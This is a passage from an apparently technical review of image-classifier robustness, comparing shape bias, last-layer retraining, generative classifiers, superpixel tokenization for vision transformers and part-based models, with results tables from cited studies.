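Their experiment is stronger evidence against the importance of shape bias than against the second claim. A network trained on edge drawings may come to depend on crisp contours, which noise and blur damage directly, so it would have replaced texture with another fragile local pattern. The result for the blend is harder to dismiss, because the network trained on it gained about 20 points on damaged pictures while still doing well on shuffled ones. Evidently, a network can become much more robust without relying much less on local patterns.

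### Comparing 48 versions of one network

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) looked for a general relation between shape bias and robustness. They collected 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained, all without outside data. Earlier comparisons had often mixed network designs, and many of the correlations they reported disappeared among networks of the same design.

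Five of the networks show how weak the relation is. "Attack" is accuracy after an adversarial attack that changes each pixel value by at most 0.5/255.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 0.21 | 76.2% | 41.1% | 0.03% | 36.2% | 18.4% |
| Repainted pictures only | 0.81 | 60.2% | 39.8% | 2.4% | 40.2% | 12.3% |
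| Adversarial, changes up to 8/255 | 0.72 | 54.5% | 28.8% | 2.1% | 34.8% | 52.6% |
| Heavy distortions (DeepAugment and AugMix) | 0.52 | 75.8% | 59.5% | 3.9% | 46.8% | 40.4% |
| Modern recipe (TorchVision V2) | 0.17 | 80.3% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 41.6% | 39.9% |

The modern recipe improved every score but made the network slightly more biased towards texture. The heavy distortions also improved robustness, but they made the network much more biased towards shape. The only consistent pattern across all 48 networks was that those with more shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

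The original network scores near zero on ImageNet-A because its makers chose pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Another ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 1.9%, so the first small improvement on ImageNet-A means little. The large improvements all came from networks with a strong texture bias.

Shape bias did correlate moderately with accuracy on drawings, paintings and repainted pictures among the networks without adversarial training. This makes sense, since a sketch of a cat keeps its shape but not the texture of its fur. The adversarially trained networks did best, both on such pictures and under attack, at a shape bias of about 0.5, and did worse above and below that. The networks that resisted attack best had all had adversarial training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of shape bias from that of the training.

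Gavrikov and Keuper also measured how well the networks classified images using only their high frequencies. Networks with a slight ability to do this tended to do better on everything except attacks. The second claim predicts the opposite for fine detail. They caution that the test datasets may share shortcuts with the training data.

A weak correlation does not rule out an effect. Adversarial training raises shape bias but lowers accuracy on foggy pictures, possibly for reasons unrelated to shape. The 15 adversarially trained networks among the 48 could therefore hide a real benefit of shape. Still, the collection shows that shape bias is a poor guide for predicting or improving robustness.

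### The kind of damage matters

*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found that networks with more shape bias were usually more robust to changes of style and less robust to noise. But the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted pictures became more robust to noise. *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2024) studied each kind of damage separately and intervened in both directions.

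They trained two ResNet-50 networks on 64 categories of animals and 64 of manufactured objects. For the shape-biased network, they replaced each training picture half the time with an edge drawing or a map of its least repetitive parts. For the texture-biased network, they replaced each picture half the time with a shuffled version, which rewards the network for using small pieces of the picture.

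| Damage | Shape-biased | Texture-biased |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 32.1% | 23.4% |
| Snow | 39.5% | 28.3% |
| Fog | 54.6% | 43.6% |
| Defocus blur | 42.4% | 42.7% |
| Zoom blur | 44.2% | 50.8% |
| Elastic distortion | 56.6% | 60.5% |
| Average of 15 kinds | 45.6% | 41.3% |

The shape-biased network did better on ten kinds of damage, while the texture-biased network did better on all four kinds of blur and on elastic distortion, which bends the picture. Qiu and colleagues explain that blur and bending alter an object's contours more than its texture. The average supports the second claim, but the comparison did not include a network with ordinary training. The 4.3-point gap could therefore mean that training on edges helps, that training on shuffled pieces hurts, or both.

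It could also reflect how closely the training pictures resembled the damaged ones, as Qiu and colleagues recognise. They repeated the comparison with AugMix, which applies random distortions to the training pictures. A network trained with only the colour distortions scored 68.9% on low-contrast pictures and 46.4% on defocus blur, while one trained with only the spatial distortions, such as rotation, scored 45.1% and 57.1%. The colour distortions include automatic contrast adjustment, so the first network had been trained on pictures similar to those in the low-contrast test. A network trained with both sets had the best average, 61.5%, compared with 58.1% and 55.4% for the other two.

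Whether shape or texture is more useful also depends on the category. Networks trained and tested only on shape versions of the pictures recognised 72% of the manufactured objects and 68% of the animals. Those trained and tested only on texture versions recognised 64% of the objects and 75% of the animals. Discarding texture is therefore likely to reduce accuracy more on animals than on manufactured objects.

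These experiments contradict the general form of the second claim for damage such as noise, fog and blur. Using less texture helps with some kinds of damage but hurts with others, and training on varied pictures improves robustness more, and more reliably. The claim has stronger support for shortcuts such as backgrounds, where researchers can change how much a network uses a cue without changing anything else.

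### Retraining only the last layer

A network may misclassify a waterbird in a forest because it never learned what waterbirds look like, or because it did learn this but gives the background more weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested these two explanations on the Waterbirds dataset, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. After ordinary training, the network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, and it rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds in their usual settings scored 38.4% with the original backgrounds and 94% with grey ones. Both networks could recognise the birds almost as well as one trained on grey backgrounds (95.5%).

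The remedy, called deep feature reweighting, changes only the last layer, which turns the features h(x) that the earlier layers extract from a picture x into category scores. The method has three steps:

1. Train the network in the usual way on all the data.
2. Collect a small set of pictures in which every combination of label and background is equally common.
3. Compute h(x) for these pictures, discard the old weights and fit new ones, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

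In the small set, the background no longer predicts the label, so the new weights favour features of the bird. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. A second test was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with blond men making up only 1% of the training pictures. Worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network and needs a group label for every training picture, reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on the celebrity photographs.

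However, average accuracy on Waterbirds would fall from 98.1% to 94.2% if the test pictures had the same mix of backgrounds as the training data, because the network would no longer use a cue that usually works.

This is the best evidence for a version of the second claim. Only the weights on the features change, so the failures on Waterbirds must come largely from how much the network relies on the background. But a forest or a lake is not a small local pattern, so the result supports a claim about shortcuts more than one about patches.

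Retraining the last layer also helps to explain the gains from repainted pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues kept an ordinary ResNet-50's features and refitted only its last layer on a mixture of ordinary and repainted pictures. This raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 30.6%, close to the 34.7% of a network with all its layers trained on the same mixture. The two networks were almost equally accurate on ImageNet. On ImageNet-C, however, the refitted network improved only from 39.8% to 40.7%, while the fully trained one reached 45.7%. Most of the extra robustness therefore comes from better features in the earlier layers rather than from giving shape more weight.

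Ordinary networks still contain some robust features. Mummadi and colleagues froze a network's filters and adjusted only its normalisation layers, which rescale and shift each filter's output. Adjusting these layers on blurred pictures raised accuracy on blur from 43.0% to 77.3%. They present this as a way to study the network, because the adjustment used the same kind of damage as the test, which a user rarely knows in advance.

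Last-layer retraining likewise requires someone to know the shortcut and find pictures that break it. Kirichenko and colleagues mention a later variant that avoids group labels by giving more weight to held-out pictures with a high error. The method also fails if the network has not learned the relevant features. In one artificial test, each picture had a handwritten digit above a car or a truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the researchers could not recover the vehicle well from the network's features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

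Kirichenko and colleagues also reduced a ResNet-50's reliance on backgrounds in ImageNet-9 by refitting the last layer on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Preparing this training data required cutting out the objects, so the method still uses regions, but the trained network classifies ordinary, undivided photographs. A method that divides every picture into regions should therefore have to outperform this simpler alternative.

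### Modelling the whole picture

Instead of learning only what separates the labels, a generative classifier learns how likely a picture x is for each label y, written p(x | y). It then chooses the label with the highest value of

log p(x | y) + log p(y),

where p(y) is how common the label is. To model pictures of cows well, it has to account for the animal as well as the grass, even if the grass alone would identify the label.

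Suppose that 95% of cows and 5% of camels stand on grass, that both animals are equally common, and that the animal's appearance doesn't depend on the ground. The evidence for "cow" over "camel" is then the sum of two parts:

log [p(animal | cow) / p(animal | camel)] + log [p(ground | cow) / p(ground | camel)]

Grass adds log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 to the evidence for "cow". If the animal's appearance is 100 times as likely for a camel as for a cow, it subtracts log(100) ≈ 4.6, and the classifier correctly outputs "camel". An ideal ordinary classifier would weigh the cues the same way, but a real one may never learn enough about the animal from its training.

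The method needs only pictures and category labels, not a list of shortcuts or a balanced dataset. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* reports that such classifiers avoid shortcuts that ordinary ones learn. The formula implies that they should struggle if every cow in the training data stands on grass and no camel does, because the evidence from the ground then has no limit and can outweigh any evidence from the animal. Most of a photograph may also be background, so small errors in modelling it could outweigh the evidence from the object. The model also has to compute a likelihood for every category, or 1,000 for each ImageNet picture.

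The high shape bias of some generative models is weaker evidence of robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper's collection includes an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on noisy images, a method from research on generative classifiers. It never learned to generate images, yet its shape bias was 0.51, compared with 0.21 for the original network. Its accuracy was 3 points higher on ImageNet-C but 9 points lower on ordinary images.

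### More data and larger models

Much of what last-layer retraining recovered on Waterbirds probably came from pretraining. The networks had learned from ImageNet's photographs before they saw Waterbirds' images of birds pasted onto backgrounds, which may be why they could recognise birds even when the background predicted every training label. Pretraining can work without anyone identifying the shortcut, but it requires a large dataset in which the useful features help with the training task.

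More data can improve a network without changing its bias toward texture. Gavrikov and Keuper tested a ResNet-50 trained on an additional 100 million images. It generally performed better than the original network but had the same shape bias, 0.21. They note that earlier studies of larger models found that shape bias and robustness rose together. Those studies changed several things at once, so shape bias may have risen alongside robustness without causing it to improve.

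Retraining the last layer of a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet, raised its shape bias and its accuracy on ImageNet-C but did not improve its accuracy on ImageNet-R.

The gap between classifiers and people that started this debate has narrowed on at least one test. CLIP did about as well as people on the finer shuffle by Burgert and colleagues, but this doesn't show that it matches people in fog or on unusual objects. The ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R figures in these studies come mostly from ResNet-50 networks trained before 2025, so they are a poor guide to how the large vision-language models of 2026 compare with people.

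## Grouping similar pixels into superpixels

The third claim is that grouping pixels into regions removes local patterns and keeps what identifies the object. Superpixels are the easiest way to try this, because an algorithm can find them from colour and position alone, without training or any knowledge of objects. How much they remove depends on what the classifier receives from each region. If it receives only the average colour, fur texture and stray pixels largely disappear, but most classifiers built on superpixels receive much more.

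### How SLIC divides a picture

The standard algorithm is SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), from Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2010), in *SLIC Superpixels*. It describes each pixel by five numbers, three for its colour and two for its position, and then groups pixels whose numbers are close:

1. Choose the number of regions K. For a picture of N pixels, place K centres on a grid with spacing S = √(N/K). Shift each centre to the spot in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood where the colour changes least, so that it doesn't start on an edge.
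2. Compare each centre with the pixels in a square 2S wide around it, and assign every pixel to the centre at the smallest distance D.
3. Move each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centres hardly move.
5. Attach any stray fragments to a neighbouring region. Gay, Lecoutre and colleagues call the pixels in such fragments "orphans" until another region adopts them.

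The distance combines colour and position:

D = d_colour + (m/S) · d_position

The compactness m sets how much distance in the image counts relative to difference in colour. Regions stay nearly square when m is high and become ragged as they follow colour when m is low. A 224 × 224 picture with K = 196 has S = 16, so the regions start out much like the 16 × 16 squares of a standard vision transformer. With m = 10, a common setting, a distance of 16 pixels from a centre then counts as much as a colour difference of 10 units.

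SLIC puts the white and black patches of a dairy cow in different regions, and may put part of a brown cow in the same region as a brown fence. Producing regions that match whole objects or their parts requires some knowledge of objects.

### What averaging removes

Suppose a classifier sees only the average of each region. If someone changes pixel i by δᵢ, the average over a region of n pixels changes by

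δ̄ = (1/n) · Σ δᵢ.

The effect depends on how the changes are arranged:

- Independent random noise with standard deviation σ shrinks to σ/√n. In a region of 256 pixels, that is a sixteenth of its original strength.
- Changes that alternate between +ε and −ε cancel.
- A single altered pixel shrinks to 1/n of its size. The planted pixels of Wu and colleagues, which could change a colour by its full range, would move the average of 256 pixels by about one of the 255 brightness steps.
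- A uniform shift of ε passes through whole.

Averaging over fixed 16 × 16 squares removes just as much noise as averaging over superpixels. But superpixels blur less across the edges of objects, so they preserve the cow's outline better.

Averaging has much the same strengths and weaknesses as a low-pass filter. It keeps broad patterns, including low-frequency shortcuts like those Şirin and colleagues found. It should help little against fog, which covers each region almost evenly.

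### The largest shift an attacker can cause

The linear classifier from the account of tiny perturbations gives an exact limit. Let it multiply each number of a picture by a weight wᵢ, but replace every number with its region's average first. All the weights in region r then act on the same average, so only their sum matters:

W_r = Σ wᵢ, over the numbers i in region r.

If the boundaries stay fixed and no number changes by more than ε, no average can change by more than ε either. The score therefore shifts by at most

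ε · Σ_r |W_r|.

The attacker reaches this limit by shifting each region uniformly, up where W_r is positive and down where it is negative. Without averaging, the limit is ε · Σ |wᵢ|, which is at least as large because averaging lets weights of opposite sign within a region cancel.

In the earlier example, 150,528 weights with an average absolute value of 0.001 allowed a shift of up to 2.4 at ε = 4/255. We can divide the same picture into 196 regions of 256 pixels, each with three colour averages. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.001 and a random sign, |W_r| is typically about 0.013, and the limit falls to about 0.12, a twentieth as large. If all the weights within each region share a sign, the limit stays at 2.4.

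The twentyfold reduction is misleading, because a classifier whose weights have random signs within every region relied on fine detail that averaging removes. It would lose accuracy, and its developer would retrain it on the averages. Retraining can make the weights on the averages much larger, since the classifier must separate the categories using 588 numbers rather than 150,528. If the summed weights grow twentyfold, the limit is the same as it was before averaging.

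We can't expect retraining to avoid fragile cues either. In the earlier example, each of 10,000 numbers averaged 1/255 in cats and −1/255 in dogs, with a standard deviation of 10/255. If we group them into 100 regions of 100, each region's average is still 1/255 for cats, but its standard deviation falls to 1/255, which makes it a much better cue. An attacker with ε = 4/255 can still move it to −3/255, because averaging reduces random variation but not a shift applied to every number.

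The limit also depends on the region boundaries staying fixed. SLIC assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, so a tiny change can move a pixel from one region to another if it is almost equally near to both centres. Suppose, measuring colour by brightness alone, that a region on a cow has 256 pixels with an average of 100, and the neighbouring region on a fence has 256 pixels with an average of 180. The fence region includes 64 shadowed pixels of brightness 140, which are also about halfway between the two centres in position. If a small perturbation makes these 64 pixels switch to the cow's region, the cow's average rises from 100 to 108 and the fence's from 180 to 193. Both averages change by more than 4 steps, even if ε limits each pixel's change to 4.

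### From regions to tokens

Most current work on superpixels uses them in vision transformers, where they replace square patches. A standard vision transformer can use one matrix to turn every patch into a token because all patches contain the same number of pixels. Superpixels vary in size and shape, so each design needs another way to turn each one into a vector of fixed length.

*A Spitting Image* (Aasan, Kolbjørnsen and colleagues, 2024) presents SPiT, which builds regions by merging similar pixels. Every pixel starts as its own region, and in each round every region joins its most similar neighbour. Four rounds reduce a 224 × 224 picture to 197 regions on average, almost exactly the number of squares a standard transformer uses. SPiT then cuts out the box around each region, blanks the pixels that belong to other regions and rescales the result to a fixed size. It adds the region's position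 and shape, and describes its texture with a histogram of the brightness gradients inside it.

SPFormer (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) learns its regions during training. It starts from squares of 4 × 4 pixels and assigns each square partly to several nearby superpixels. Attention computes the proportions, and later layers revise them. Alongside the superpixels, the model keeps a second branch at the finer resolution.

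*Superpixel Tokenization for Vision Transformers* (Lew, Jang and colleagues, 2024) presents SuiT, a model that uses SLIC to group pixels into superpixels. A convolutional layer with 7 × 7 filters first computes features across the picture, and the model adds a learned code for position. For each superpixel, it then joins the average and the maximum of every feature into one token.

All three designs still pass local patterns to the classifier. SPiT smooths the picture before it searches for regions, but its classifier receives the unsmoothed pixels. SPFormer is designed to preserve local detail. SuiT uses the maximum of each feature in a region, which one strong response can set regardless of the other pixels. A planted pixel that averaging would dilute by a factor of 256 could pass through the maximum undiluted, although nobody seems to have tested this. The derivation for region averages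 therefore doesn't apply to any of these models.

Keeping finer detail improved accuracy in both SPiT and SuiT. SPiT did worse than square patches without its texture histogram and about as well with it. When Lew and colleagues replaced SuiT's learned features with raw colours, accuracy in their smallest model fell from 75.7% to 66.5%. That version is closest to classifying from plain colour regions, though it still included the maximum as well as the average.

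### How much the shape of the regions adds

The usual baseline for these models is DeiT, which uses square patches and also trains on ImageNet alone. The small models have about 22 million weights and the base models about 87 million.

| Model | Regions | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | Squares | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| SPiT | Merged superpixels | 75.0% | 80.4% |
| SPFormer | Learned superpixels | 81.0% | 82.4% |
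| SuiT | SLIC superpixels | 80.9% | 82.3% |

SPiT's results for its small and base models aren't comparable, because Aasan and colleagues fine-tuned only the base model at a higher resolution. At that resolution, the base model used an average of 557 regions per picture, compared with DeiT's 196 squares, but was still less accurate than DeiT. SPFormer and SuiT were more accurate than DeiT by about a point in the small size and half a point in the base size.

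These gains need not come from the superpixels, since SPFormer and SuiT also changed how the transformer gets its features. Lew and colleagues ran the most useful check. They kept the rest of SuiT's smallest model as it was and changed only the regions, or only the way the model summarises them:

| Smallest model | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeiT, square patches | 72.2% |
| SuiT, square regions | 75.1% |
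| SuiT, SLIC with compactness 10 | 75.7% |
| SuiT, SLIC with compactness 100 | 75.5% |
| SuiT, SLIC with compactness 1 | 74.4% |
| SuiT, regions from the watershed algorithm | 73.9% |
| SuiT, compactness 10, averages only | 73.2% |
| SuiT, compactness 10, maxima only | 75.5% |

SuiT beats DeiT by 3.5 points, and it still leads by 2.9 points when its regions are plain squares. Using superpixels instead of squares adds 0.6 points at the best setting, but does worse at two other settings. The last two rows weaken the averaging argument, because using maxima alone works almost as well as using both maxima and averages, while using averages alone scores 2.5 points lower than using both.

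Results from SPiT also suggest that the exact boundaries matter little. Aasan and colleagues tested a trained SPiT network with random tiles, drawn without regard to the image's content, in place of its superpixels. Accuracy dropped only slightly as long as the network had the texture histogram. It should have dropped much more if the network recognised objects by the outlines of its regions.

The best evidence for superpixels is more recent and comes from *Differentiable Hierarchical Visual Tokenization*, in which Aasan, Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with square patches and with learned superpixels under the same regime. Their method, ∂HT, computes a feature vector for every pixel and merges similar neighbours until one region covers the whole picture. It then picks a division from the resulting hierarchy by balancing how well constant regions describe the picture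 against the number of regions.

Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.9% to 83.2% for the base model but only from 79.9% to 80.0% for the small one. The base model used 246 tokens per picture rather than 197, which may account for a little of its gain. Lew and colleagues' base model improved by 0.2 points when it used up to 256 superpixels instead of 196. The gain grew with model size here but shrank with model size for SuiT, so the results show no obvious trend that would extend to larger models.

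∂HT passes on local detail too. Before it extracts a region's token, it changes every pixel x in the region to

x̂ = x − x̄ + c,

where x̄ is the region's average colour and c is a colour that the network computes from its learned features. Averaging would keep x̄ and discard each pixel's difference from it. ∂HT replaces x̄ and keeps the differences, and Aasan and colleagues chose this form so as not to alter the local texture. Whatever explains the extra 1.3 points, it isn't the removal of local patterns.

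### Harder pictures

Lew and colleagues also tested SuiT on ImageNet-A and on ImageNet-O, which has objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The ImageNet-O score, out of 100, measures how well the model's confidence separates these objects from familiar ones.

| Model size | ImageNet-A, DeiT | ImageNet-A, SuiT | ImageNet-O, DeiT | ImageNet-O, SuiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 7.0% | 11.1% | 17.4 | 19.8 |
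| Small | 19.2% | 22.5% | 20.9 | 23.3 |
| Base | 27.9% | 29.5% | 24.6 | 26.7 |

SuiT did better in every comparison. Lew and colleagues attribute this to SuiT relying less on features that are easy to learn but don't generalise, which is close to the argument for grouping. On ImageNet-A the base model gained 1.6 points, three times its gain on ordinary pictures, so higher overall accuracy doesn't fully explain the improvement.

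But the two models were also trained differently. For SuiT, Lew and colleagues switched off MixUp, which blends pairs of training pictures and their labels. They set random erasing, which blanks part of a picture, to fill the gap with one colour instead of coloured noise. They also limited the size of each training step, adjusted the learning rate and used stronger regularisation, particularly in the base model, because SuiT overfitted faster than DeiT.

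Changes of this kind can greatly affect scores on ImageNet-A, where a modern training recipe alone sharply raised a ResNet-50's score in Gavrikov and Keuper's collection. Testing square regions on ImageNet-A would have settled the question for SuiT, but Lew and colleagues report that test only for ordinary ImageNet accuracy. If squares kept five sixths of the gain there, they may also have kept most of it on ImageNet-A.

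Mei and colleagues claim that SPFormer resists rotation and occlusion. They support the occlusion claim only with example pictures. For rotation, they compared a small SPFormer with a small DeiT, both using coarse regions equivalent to squares of 32 × 32 pixels. Turning the pictures by 45 degrees lowered SPFormer's accuracy by 11 points, from 77.9% to 66.9%, and DeiT's by nearly 14, from 73.3% to 59.5%. At 15 degrees, SPFormer lost slightly more than DeiT. This SPFormer also had extra convolutional layers at its input, which raised its accuracy on unrotated pictures by 1.5 points, and the test doesn't separate their effect from that of the superpixels.

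The comparison for ∂HT was the fairest, and its results on ImageNet-v2 are the cleanest evidence that superpixel tokens help on new data. On this new set of photographs, collected in much the same way as the original test set, ∂HT raised the small model's accuracy from 68.1% to 69.2% and the base model's from 71.1% to 72.8%. These gains are somewhat larger than those on ImageNet itself. However, ImageNet-v2 is a mild test because it contains no fog, drawings or misleading backgrounds.

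Newer designs mostly have other goals. *Representation Learning with Adaptive Superpixel Coding* (2025) starts from ordinary patches and adds a layer that merges them into regions. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026), which trains on images and long descriptions, averages convolutional features within 196 superpixels. It finds the superpixels with a small neural network because SLIC runs on the CPU and can slow training on GPUs. This saves time but makes the regions depend on another trained network, which is the concern behind the fourth claim.

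A rule that needs no training can also give inconsistent results on unfamiliar pictures. *Learning Hierarchical Patch Splitting Policies for Faster Vision Transformers* (2026) compares a learned way of splitting a picture into larger and smaller squares with an earlier method that uses a fixed threshold. Across five other datasets, the share of tokens used by the earlier method ranged from 50% to 89% and was lowest on sketches. Any method that divides pictures by their content, including into superpixels, could have the same problem, since a threshold that suits photographs may not suit line drawings. However, this comparison used squares rather than superpixels, and the share of tokens does not measure accuracy.

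No published study appears to compare superpixel and square tokens on ImageNet-C with the same training. Such a test would show whether the gains persist under noise, blur and fog, the corruptions that the averaging argument is about.

### Attacks that respect the regions

A defence that averages within superpixels relies on the attacker's changes varying from pixel to pixel, but an attacker can instead change every pixel in a superpixel by the same amount. Dong, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Superpixel-Guided Attentional Adversarial Attack*, showed that such perturbations can still fool classifiers, and that they survived defences based on image processing considerably better than ordinary perturbations did. Ho, Nguyen and Le (2026), in *SPARC*, likewise found that perturbations shaped to superpixels succeed against an Inception v3 network.

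Averaging the pixels in a region preserves any change that is uniform across it. If the defender's regions match the attacker's, averaging therefore gives no protection, and if they match only roughly, much of the change should still remain. The result of Ho and colleagues is for Inception v3, an ordinary convolutional network, so it shows that such perturbations exist but not how well they would work on a classifier that averages within superpixels. Retraining on averages might make that classifier harder or easier to fool in this way.

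An adaptive attack would have to include the grouping step, which makes weak tests more likely. SLIC assigns each pixel wholly to one region, so gradients give an attacker no useful signal about how to move a boundary. A standard attack might therefore fail even on a fragile classifier, a problem that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes. SPFormer and ∂HT would be easier to test properly because their grouping is designed to pass gradients through.

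There appear to be no published adaptive attacks on SPiT, SPFormer, SuiT or ∂HT, and no published superpixel defence that has withstood an adaptive attack. Without such results, the √n reduction soundly predicts the effect of random noise, but it is a poor guide to adversarial attacks.

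## Segmenting an object into parts before naming it

Superpixels group pixels by colour, and most classifiers built on them still receive the fine texture inside each region. A part-based classifier instead learns from hand-drawn outlines which pixels belong to a head, a leg or a wheel, and it can pass only those part labels to the step that names the object. It is therefore a stricter test of the third claim, that grouping pixels removes local patterns and keeps what identifies the object.

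### A map of parts and a tiny classifier

*Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues, 2023) splits classification into two stages. A segmenter gives every pixel a score for each type of part and for the background. A tiny neural network then classifies the object from those scores alone. The segmenter is DeepLabv3+, a standard segmentation network built around a ResNet-50. The whole model has 26.7 million weights, compared with 25.6 million for an ordinary ResNet-50.

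Both stages train together on one loss:

L = (1 − c) · L_class + c · L_parts

L_class is the error in naming the object, L_parts is the average error in labelling the pixels, and c sets their relative weight. In adversarial training, the program perturbs each picture to raise L_class and computes both errors on the perturbed picture.

One version of the model, the "downsampled" one, shrinks each part's map to a 4 × 4 grid of averages. The "bounding-box" version describes each part with five numbers: a score, the row and column of its centre, and its spread in each direction. If p(h) is the share of the part's map that lies in row h, then

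centre = Σ p(h) · h  and  spread = √(Σ p(h) · (h − centre)²),

and the columns work the same way. Suppose the segmenter marks a head in a picture of 4 × 4 pixels:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows hold 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 of the head, so its vertical centre is at row 1.8 and its vertical spread is 0.75. Columns 3 and 4 hold 0.4 and 0.6, so its horizontal centre is at column 3.6 and its horizontal spread is 0.49. The score is the segmenter's raw "head" score averaged over the whole animal. If the animal covers ten pixels, with a raw score of 4 on the five head pixels and −2 on the other five, the average is 1. Apart from a rescaling of the positions, the classifier receives only (1, 1.8, 3.6, 0.75, 0.49) about the head, with no information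 about its fur.

The segmenter still receives the fur as input, however, and it does much of the classification because its part labels are specific to particular categories. A bird's head and a reptile's head, for example, have different labels. A local pattern that cannot reach the classifier can still affect which labels the segmenter assigns.

### Two comparisons of the same models

Sitawarin and colleagues ran their main tests on *PartImageNet*, a set of about 24,000 photographs from 158 ImageNet categories with the parts of each object outlined. They used 11 broad classes, such as birds and reptiles. They attacked the classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at ε = 8/255.

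They trained the models in two ways. One was standard adversarial training. The other, TRADES, adds a penalty β · D to the ordinary error, where D measures how much the network's answer changes when the picture is perturbed. A small β favours accuracy on clean pictures, and a large β favours resistance to attack. These are the results for ResNet-50 and the bounding-box model:

| Training | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, attacked | Part model, clean | Part model, attacked |
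|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.0% | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Standard adversarial | 74.7% | 37.7% | 86.5% | 39.2% |
| TRADES, β = 0.1 | 90.6% | 7.7% | 90.8% | 24.1% |
| TRADES, β = 0.2 | 88.7% | 18.2% | 89.8% | 29.7% |
| TRADES, β = 0.5 | 85.7% | 27.1% | 87.8% | 35.3% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 83.4% | 31.2% | 85.3% | 39.0% |

With standard adversarial training, the part model leads by 12 points on clean pictures but by only 1.5 under attack, which suggests that parts mainly improve ordinary accuracy. With TRADES at β = 0.1, the models are level on clean pictures and the part model leads by 16 points under attack, which suggests instead that parts mainly improve robustness.

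Both results describe the same gap between the models. Training can make either network more resistant to attack at the expense of accuracy on clean pictures. Sitawarin and colleagues compared the models once at similar attacked accuracy, where the part model leads by 12 points on clean pictures, and once at similar clean accuracy, where it leads by 14 points under attack. In the second comparison, a ResNet-50 trained with β = 0.4 and the part model with standard adversarial training both score 86.6% on clean pictures, but the ResNet-50 scores only 25.0% under attack.

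The 16-point lead also shrinks when the models are compared on clean accuracy at equal accuracy under attack. Near 90% clean accuracy, a network can become much more resistant to attack by losing a little clean accuracy. ResNet-50 could match the part model's 24.1% under attack by giving up about three and a half points on clean pictures. The part model is better along the whole range, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on which pair of numbers is compared. Even the part model is wrong on about three in five attacked pictures.

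### Damage, texture and changed backgrounds

For tests without an attacker, Sitawarin and colleagues trained ten copies of each model in the ordinary way. On images with the 15 kinds of damage from ImageNet-C, average accuracy was 82.3% for ResNet-50 and 85.8% for the bounding-box part model. The part model did better on every kind, including fog (90.9% against 86.7%) and zoom blur (70.8% against 67.4%), so its gains were more even than those from the low-pass filter.

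Accuracy rose from 58.6% to 65.1% on objects pasted onto backgrounds from another class. Removing the background channel from the classifier's input made no clear difference, so the classifier had apparently learned to ignore it. Accuracy rose from 40.6% to 45.7% on pictures repainted with another texture, which is still low for a model whose classifier receives no texture information. The segmenter had presumably mislabelled many of the repainted parts.

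The part models were also about one point more accurate on clean pictures, which explains some of these gains but not most of them. In the same paper, adversarial training brought no improvement on these three tests, so the models that best resist attacks are not the ones that best handle fog or new backgrounds. The part models in these tests were trained in the ordinary way and would have no resistance to AutoAttack at 8/255.

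### Where the gain comes from

The part model differs from ResNet-50 in its narrow channel between the stages and in its extra labels. Sitawarin and colleagues varied these separately in the downsampled model, always with standard adversarial training:

| Model | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Two stages, no part labels | 76.9% | 39.6% |
| Two stages, outlines of whole objects | 83.5% | 39.2% |
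| Two stages, outlines of parts | 85.6% | 39.4% |
| Part labels, but no narrow channel | 85.7% | 39.4% |
| Part labels, and the classifier also sees the picture | 82.6% | 38.7% |

Most of the gain in clean accuracy comes from the labels. Without them, the two-stage design adds only about two points, both on clean pictures and under attack. Outlines of whole objects provide most of the benefit, so dividing the object into parts matters less than locating it.

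The fifth row fits the third claim least well. In that model, the classifier uses the segmenter's rich internal features instead of the finished map, so nothing forces it to discard local patterns, yet it does just as well. Adding the raw picture did lower accuracy, and Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that it gives an attacker a way around the segmenter. Together, the two rows suggest that learning to label parts improves the network's internal features, and that restricting the classifier to the finished map adds little once the network has those features.

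The arrangement of the parts seems to matter little as well. When the researchers replaced each part's 4 × 4 map with a single average, removing all information about position, accuracy stayed at 83.9% on clean images and 39.9% on attacked ones. With only 11 classes and part labels specific to each class, the amount of "bird head" in a picture is usually enough to identify the class.

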